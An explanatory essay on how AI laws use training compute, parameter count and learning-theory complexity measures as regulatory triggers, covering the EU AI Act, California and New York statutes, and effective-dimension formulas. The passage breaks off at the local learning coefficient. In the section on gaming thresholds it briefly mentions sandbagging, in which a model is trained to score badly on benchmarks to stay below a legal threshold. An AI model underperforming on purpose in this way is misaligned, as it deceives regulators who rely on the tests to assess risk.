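# Compute, Parameter Count and Effective Complexity as Triggers for AI Regulation

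## What a regulatory threshold does and what it can measure

A regulatory threshold for artificial intelligence is a measured value above which a law presumes that extra duties apply to a model or the company that develops it. Typical duties are to notify an authority, test the model, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Legislators want these duties to apply to models with dangerous capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out autonomous cyberattacks. These capabilities are hard to measure directly, so laws use a proxy, which is a quantity that companies and officials can measure and that roughly correlates with dangerous capability.

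Most laws of this kind use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A few legal texts mention the parameter count, the number of adjustable numbers inside the model. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems generalise from examples, offers other measures meant to capture how much of a model's capacity is in use. The choice matters because a model that is much larger than another by one measure can be smaller by a different measure.

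### Why a law needs a cheap first test

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires a finished model, specialists, time and computing power. No regulator could test every model, and most would not be worth testing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore describes the compute threshold as an "initial filter". A developer can easily calculate a model's training compute and immediately see whether the law applies. The regulator's staff can then concentrate on the few models above the threshold, and other developers avoid the cost of compliance.

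Other fields of law use thresholds the same way. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a fuller study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose. This threshold identifies platforms where any harm would be widespread, but reaching it is not treated as proof that a platform does harm.

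Likewise, crossing a training compute threshold starts an inquiry but does not determine its result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny rather than an end in itself. The AI Act broadly follows this pattern. A company may try to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk, and the authorities may designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

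Any filter will burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that people differ over which error they would rather accept. The harm from a false alarm depends on the duty attached to the threshold. If a developer only has to notify a regulator, a false alarm means some unnecessary paperwork, but if it had to withhold the model, it could lose its whole investment. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that legislators should attach light and provisional duties to crude measures, and keep heavy or final ones for measures that follow risk more closely. They would use a compute threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, then use capability tests to determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Many other duties, such as those on copyright or discrimination in hiring, would not depend on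 compute under their scheme.

The choice of what to measure is also separate from the choice of number. Someone who thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is too low may still agree with counting operations. Raising the threshold to 10^26 will not satisfy a critic who thinks the count is meaningless.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. The average error of these predictions is called the loss. Further training, called post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions and strengthens particular skills,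 such as coding.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. The measure is a total, unlike a chip's speed, which is given in operations per second. The law-journal article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at full speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that pace a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers run thousands of chips side by side.

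Running the finished model also takes operations, known as inference compute. Producing one answer takes far fewer operations than training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute for inference than it used for training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how existing rules treat the use of models, found that every threshold regime it examined counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference.

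Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model of this kind, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one shared expert that always runs and 256 others. The model scores how well each of the 256 suits the token and runs the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion, about one in eighteen, are active for any one token. The storage a model needs depends on its total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic depends on its active parameters.

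### The approximation C = 6ND

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the size of its training set can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only active parameters. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how a language model's loss depends on its size, data and compute.

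The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per weight for each token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model passes a token through its layers to make a prediction, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2N operations per token. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, describes two computations in every layer of this pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which is needed to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to adjust the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4N. The total is 6N for each token, and 6ND for all of them.

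The practice of counting only active parameters is almost as old as the formula. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared that model with the older T5 and counted only half of T5's parameters, because only half of them handle a given token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same convention to current mixture-of-experts models.

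The formula omits part of the computation for attention, the operation in language models that relates each token to the ones before it. This part grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because it was small for the models they studied, and the GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically less than 10 percent of the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 percent. A gap of that size rarely matters for a legal threshold set at a round power of ten. It could matter more if developers trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or longer, for which Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula.

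### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Two models from 2024 show how much parameter count and training compute can diverge. Both have long since been surpassed by newer models, but their developers published the figures needed for the formula.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's largest Llama 3 model as a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

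| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Error on unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test | 52.8 | 64.4 |

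The hardware gives a rough check on the DeepSeek figure. Dividing it by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining that the company reports gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. The chips are a version of Nvidia's H100. Erben and colleagues put the H100's top speed at close to 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and developers never reach the top speed in practice, so the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

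DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times as many parameters as the Llama model but took less than a tenth of the compute, so it would rank first under a law that counted parameters and a distant second under one that counted operations. The compute estimate also depends on whether the drafter defines N as total or active parameters. Using total parameters would put DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, while using active parameters puts it at a third of that threshold. The active count is the right one for estimating compute, since an expert that does not run performs no arithmetic.

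*ÜberWeb* lists a similar pair. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, is listed at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, is listed at 1.3 × 10^24. Qwen3-8B took more compute to train, though it has one-fiftieth of Trinity Large's total parameters.

Neither ranking is a good guide to which of the two 2024 models was more able. DeepSeek tested both before post-training. V3 led on most benchmarks, scoring 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 65.2 against 54.9 on a programming test, while Llama led on some tests of reading and common sense and was very slightly better at predicting unseen text. DeepSeek was testing its own product, but the results show no sign of a tenfold advantage for Llama. They don't support using parameter count either, because Qwen2.5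 72B, a dense model with less than a fifth of Llama's parameters, also beat Llama on MMLU-Pro and on mathematics in the same comparison. Capability also depends on the quality of the data and of the training method, which neither N nor D measures.

### The candidate measures

Legislators have more than two quantities to choose from. The main candidates are these:

- Parameter count is the number of weights in a model, either in total or active for one token.
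- Training compute is the number of operations spent on training; a refinement, effective compute, adjusts the figure for better algorithms, so that equal values should mean roughly equal capability.
- Effective-complexity measures, from learning theory, estimate how much of a model's capacity is in use, for instance by counting the directions in which a change to the weights noticeably changes the predictions.
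- Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage.
- Tested capability is performance on set tasks, which may be general benchmarks or trials of one specific danger.
- Developer size is a property of the company, such as its revenue or number of employees, and says nothing about any single model.

Opinion is split on using developer size as a trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. By contrast, the expert group that California's governor convened in 2024 warned that thresholds such as headcount "may inadvertently ignore key players" and thought training compute was possibly the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report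 on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). DeepSeek's reported costs give the warning some support. The company put the cost of the chips for V3's training, at rental prices, at about $5.6 million. That sum excludes all the earlier research, but a fairly small firm could raise it.

A law can also combine measures. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, California's statute covers developers of models above a compute threshold and classifies them as "large" if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year.

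### Four questions for any measure

*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, which Arnold, Bullock and colleagues wrote for the California group, calls for a trigger definition that tracks risk, resists circumvention, and is clear and flexible. Heim and Koessler name six useful features of training compute. Four questions cover most of what a good trigger needs: whether the measure tracks dangerous capability, whether anyone can know it early enough to act, whether an outsider can check it, and whether a developer can lower it without lowering the model's capability.

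Tracking is the hardest to establish because training compute is linked to risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect. The correlation between compute and loss is the strongest. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers loss by about 11 percent. Loss is a less reliable guide to capability, since skill at a particular task can stay near zero and then jump. In the work on GPT-3, arithmetic rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. How capability relates to risk depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions can withstand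 an attack. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability is growing less predictable, with small models often outperforming larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that the AI Act has a second route for designating models below the threshold and that compute is still useful for identifying the most advanced models.

The timing of a measurement matters because some precautions have to be in place before training starts, such as securing the developer's computers against theft of the model. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers have a rough parameter count one to three months before the main training run, which takes two to six months, and a firm figure for compute a few days to two weeks before the run starts. Loss becomes available only as training proceeds, although the early part of the curve allows a fair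 forecast of the rest. Capability tests have to wait for a trained model, as do effective-complexity measures that depend on the trained weights.

Compute is also easier for outsiders to check. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design. Checking compute with the formula requires the architecture and the size of the training set, which companies often keep secret. Anyone with access to a model can test its capabilities, but the version tested may differ from the one in service. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off in which training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a model after release may reflect risk well but are hard to obtain.

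Finally, developers may try to stay below a legal threshold, and some measures are easier to game than others. Parameter count is easy to reduce, because a developer can train a smaller model for longer. Meta did this with its smaller Llama 3 models because small models are cheaper to run. Developers can also lower a model's benchmark scores by training it to do badly on the test, a practice known as sandbagging. Compute is harder to game. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer that stays below the threshold also gives up some of the capability the threshold is meant to catch.

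That argument assumes that training methods stay the same, but they improve. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Heim and Koessler reasonably regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but it affects a fixed threshold in the same way. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP about two and a half years from now.

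## What the laws count

The advanced AI laws in force in the European Union and California use training compute as their trigger, as does the New York law that takes effect in January 2027. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. EU law also lets regulators designate a model below the threshold and lets developers contest the result for a model above it. The state laws have neither option, but they reserve their heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

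### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if the models pose systemic risk.

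Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

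The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the law as of 27 July 2026 with amended passages marked, and none are marked in this article.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. A developer that plans to use 2.3 × 10^25 operations will therefore usually have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

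The provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and can use benchmark scores as evidence, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The stricter duties apply while officials consider the arguments. The Commission judges "high-impact" relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model slightly above 10^25 operations should become easier to exempt as newer models overtake it, even if the threshold stays the same.

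The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters. The others are the size or quality of the training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, reach in the EU market and number of users. The annex assigns them no fixed weights, but the Commission has advised that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. A provider with new reasons may request a reassessment six months after designation.

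The Commission's power to designate models matters for cases like DeepSeek-V3, which falls outside the presumption despite its strong results against Llama 3 405B. In principle the Commission could also find high-impact capabilities directly from tests, but its guidelines left the choice of tests to later legislation. Designation is therefore the more practical way to cover such a model.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

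### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

The Act also defines which models are general-purpose, but the definition depends on "significant generality", which a company cannot easily check. Recital 98 adds a more concrete test, under which a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels).

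In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission converted this into a compute threshold. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of the model and of the training set, so one threshold can replace two.

The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations because that is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model of that size would use about 17 trillion tokens. But parameters and compute match only loosely at this scale. Of the eight models that informed the figure, the one with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took the least compute, 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The one with the fewest, 600 million, took 1.3 × 10^23 because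 it was trained on 36 trillion. The compute threshold therefore includes the smaller model and excludes the larger, the opposite of what a billion-parameter minimum would do.

The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the line is general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

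### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a company that does this takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

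The Commission made the rule relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. The limit is therefore very high for the largest models. A company modifying Llama 3 405B would need about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to reach it, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

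Compute is a weak guide to how much a modification changes a model, because a small amount of further training can remove the model's safeguards. The rule is again only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could therefore disregard the compute fraction in an unusual case, but most companies will probably rely on it.

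### Executive Order 14110 and California's vetoed bill

The United States had a federal compute threshold from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the research group LawAI, sets out the order's two definitions of that term.

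The broader definition covered models trained on broad data that contained "at least tens of billions of parameters" and were useful in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Because the parameter count was a necessary condition, a model with five billion parameters would have fallen outside this definition however dangerous it was.

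For the reporting duty itself, the order used a simpler definition until the Department of Commerce could write a technical one. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences, and set no minimum number of parameters. The biological threshold is unusual among these instruments because it depends on the type of training data. The drafters set it a thousand times lower than the general threshold for a field in which they expected smaller models to be dangerous.

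California's legislature tried two ways of supplementing the 10^26 compute threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models above the threshold and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version replaced the performance test with a cost test, covering only models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. As the LawAI paper explains, the performance test would have covered more models as algorithms improved, while the cost test would have exempted more as computing became cheaper.

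### State laws and South Korea

California's next attempt, SB 53, was enacted in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply before the total gets there.

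Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

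SB 53 has no equivalent to designation in the EU. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition by removing foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

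California also has no quick way to change its threshold. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The legislature then decides, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

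New York's RAISE Act has moved towards California's approach. The version signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them (trained to imitate them) at a cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators amended the act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new definition covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost.

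The amendment also changed which companies count as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a revenue test replaced the earlier test based on compute spending. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* had anticipated. The change matters for a company like DeepSeek because a revenue test can miss a developer that spends enough on training to meet a spending test but doesn't yet earn much.

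Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases safety duties on cumulative training compute and leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Quantity | Value | Duty triggered |
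|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | In use, not binding | Training compute and type of output | More than 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
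| EU guidelines, modified model | In use, not binding | Compute of the modification | More than one third of the original | Modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Report to the federal government |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | In force | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incident reports |
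| California SB 53, large frontier developers | In force | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | The above, plus a risk framework and risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, all frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | Additional transparency duties |
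| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Cumulative training compute | Set by presidential decree | Safety duties |

### Parameter count, inference and effective complexity

None of the instruments in the table imposes a duty because of parameter count alone. Parameter count was one element of a definition in the American order, and it is one of several criteria for designation in the EU. Annex XII of the AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex 12*, requires providers to tell companies that build on their models how many parameters the models have. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include the number when they contest a classification.

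The LawAI paper attributes this minor role to compute correlating more closely with performance than parameter count or data does. The other two measures can still be useful as partly redundant backups. Parameter count could be one for DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the compute threshold but has a large total parameter count that might draw an official's attention. But Annex XIII does not specify whether to count total or active parameters, and V3 is unusually large only by total.

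The laws also count little of the compute a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* finds that no regime attaches duties to inference, based on three cases: the EU Act, the revoked American order and a non-statutory British code. California's statute fits this pattern. It requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but only for models that have already crossed the training threshold. The EU guidelines do count the compute a model uses to generate training data that the developer keeps private, because it contributes to training.

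No instrument in the table includes effective dimension or any other effective-complexity measure. The European Commission could add one, since Article 51 allows it to supplement the compute threshold with further "benchmarks and indicators". Under Recital 111, these should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, so anyone proposing a measure from learning theory would first have to show that it predicts them.

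## Effective complexity in learning theory

A model's parameter count can be a poor guide to how it behaves. For example, if a model's prediction is the sum of two weights, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged. The model has two parameters, but only their sum affects its predictions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, mention sums like this as an easy case in which the parameter count describes a model poorly.

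Neural networks have the same redundancy on a far larger scale. Their weights can be changed a lot, in many different combinations, with hardly any effect on the outputs. Engineers use this redundancy to compress models by deleting weights or storing them with fewer digits. Similarly, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) cites a finding that adjusting 200 numbers was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90 percent of the full model's performance on a task. The paper adds that nobody knows how this figure relates to the complexity of the whole pretrained model.

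Effective-complexity measures are attempts to count only the part of a model that matters. There are several, and they give different values for the same model. Most come from research on why trained models work on new data, which is a different problem from ranking models by capability.

### The effective number of parameters

The oldest of these measures still in common use comes from regularised training, in which the developer minimises the error on the data plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with strength α, while the data pull the weights towards the values that fit best, more strongly in some directions than in others. The strength of the data's pull in a direction is the curvature λ, which is how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the best fit in that direction. The curvatures in the independent directions are the eigenvalues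 of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error.

In a single direction, suppose the data favour the value a. Training then minimises ½λ(w − a)² + ½αw², and the minimum is at w = a × λ/(λ + α). The fraction λ/(λ + α) is therefore how far the weight gets from zero towards the value the data favour. It is close to 1 if the data decide the weight and close to 0 if the penalty does. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), adds up these fractions over all k directions to get the number of parameters that the data determine well:

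N_eff = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + … + λₖ/(λₖ + α)

For a model with four parameters and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the sum works out as follows.

| Curvature λ | Contribution if α = 1 | Contribution if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Total | 2.41 | 3.49 |

The curvatures are the same in both columns, but the four parameters count as about 2.4 in one and 3.5 in the other because the count depends on α, the scale below which the analyst treats a direction as flat.

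MacKay used Bayes' rule to find the value of α that makes the observed data most probable. In his example of fitting a curve with 60 basis functions, that value was 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.0. But this method finds the best α for one model and one dataset, so it doesn't provide a common α for comparing finished language models from different companies.

The amount of data also limits the sum. Maddox and colleagues prove that for linear models with more parameters than observations, the data determine no more directions than there are observations. A linear model with 1,000 parameters and 200 observations therefore has at least 800 directions that the data do not determine. MacKay applied the same sum to neural networks in a companion paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, and noted that other researchers had derived the same quantity in different ways.

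### Fisher information

The Hessian describes how the weights affect the error. Several later measures use the Fisher information matrix instead, which describes how the weights affect the predictions themselves. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. For weights θ, let p be the probability that the model gives to an outcome. The entry of the matrix for weights i and j is

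F_ij(θ) = E[(∂ log p/∂θᵢ) × (∂ log p/∂θⱼ)]

where E is an average over inputs from the data and outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the predictions change by about ½δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of the difference between two probability distributions. Directions with an eigenvalue near zero barely affect the predictions.

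A biased coin is the simplest example. The model has one parameter, the probability of heads q, and its Fisher information is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. Raising q by 0.009 hardly changes how often a fair coin lands tails, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes tails ten times rarer.

### Effective dimension at a given amount of data

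Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, combine Fisher information with a way of measuring the dimension of fractals. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For a model with d parameters and n observations, a known result puts the complexity at about

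(d/2) × log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det F(θ) dθ

Statisticians usually read the first term as the model's dimension and the second as its geometry. Berezniuk and colleagues combine the two by multiplying F by n/2π, which turns the whole expression into the logarithm of the parameter space's volume. In this space, the distance between two settings of the weights reflects how easily one could tell them apart using n observations.

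They then use box counting to find the dimension this space appears to have. The method covers a shape with boxes of side s, counts them and divides the log of the count by |log s|. A line of length 1 needs 1/s boxes, which gives a dimension of 1, and a square with sides of length 1 needs 1/s², which gives 2. A strip narrower than one box counts as a line. Since n observations can fix a parameter only to within about 1/√n, the natural side for a box is √(2π/n).

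Suppose that F is constant, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and that each parameter runs from 0 to 1. Direction i is then √(nλᵢ/2π) boxes long, rounded up to at least one. A smooth approximation to the rounded number is √(1 + nλᵢ/2π), and multiplying over all directions gives √det(I + (n/2π)F), where I is the identity matrix. Taking the logarithm, dividing by log √(n/2π) and allowing F to vary gives the effective dimension:

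d_eff(n) = 2 × log[average over θ of √det(I + (n/2π)F̂(θ))] / log(n/2π)

F̂ is the Fisher matrix rescaled so that its eigenvalues add up to d on average. As a rule of thumb, a direction counts if its rescaled eigenvalue is above 2π/n. If the four curvatures of the earlier example are Fisher eigenvalues, the formula gives 2.4 for a thousand observations and 3.1 for a million. The result approaches 4 very slowly as n grows.

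This version averages over every possible setting of the weights, although training selects only one. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, therefore define a local effective dimension, which averages only over a small ball B of radius ε around the trained weights θ*:

d_local = 2 × log[average over B of √det(I + κF̄(θ))] / log κ, with κ = γn/(2π log n)

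F̄ is the Fisher matrix rescaled within the ball, and γ is a constant of at most 1 that Abbas and colleagues need for their theorem. The local effective dimension still depends heavily on n. For a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, they report a value of 23,474 with n set to 500,000 and 33,933 with n set to 10 million.

A newer definition, from *Fisher Width* (2026), divides the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues by the largest one, so it needs no such setting. It gives 1.1 for the example because the eigenvalue of 100 is much larger than the other three.

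### The two-scale measure

Datres, Leonardi and colleagues, in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024), wanted a measure that a developer could compute without training the model. Their two-scale effective dimension, or 2sED, is

d_ζ(ε) = ζd + (1 − ζ) × log E[det(I + ε^(ζ−1) F̂^(1/2))] / |log ε^(ζ−1)|

where E is an average over the parameter space. The smaller scale, ε, is the size of the regions used to cover the space. The larger one, ε^ζ, is the size of the blocks into which the proof first cuts the space, so that the Fisher matrix varies little within each block. The exponent ζ lies between 0 and 1, and it also sets how much weight the formula gives to the raw parameter count d.

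The theorem that supports 2sED requires ζ to be at least two-thirds, so at least two-thirds of the raw parameter count goes directly into the result. This is a difficulty for anyone hoping to replace parameter count with 2sED. For example, if ζ is two-thirds, the 2sED of a network with 900 parameters and a Fisher matrix of rank 90 tends to 630 as ε shrinks. Datres and colleagues set ζ to zero in their experiments, which removes the raw count, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

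They also derive a lower bound that a developer can compute one layer at a time. But the largest network they list has about 10,000 parameters, and they describe the eigenvalue problem for large-scale models as computationally intractable.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature is a good guide to effective complexity if the error around the trained weights is shaped like a bowl. In neural networks the error usually doesn't have this shape, because some directions are completely flat and others are flatter than any parabola. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with such models. Its main measure for a trained network is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines.

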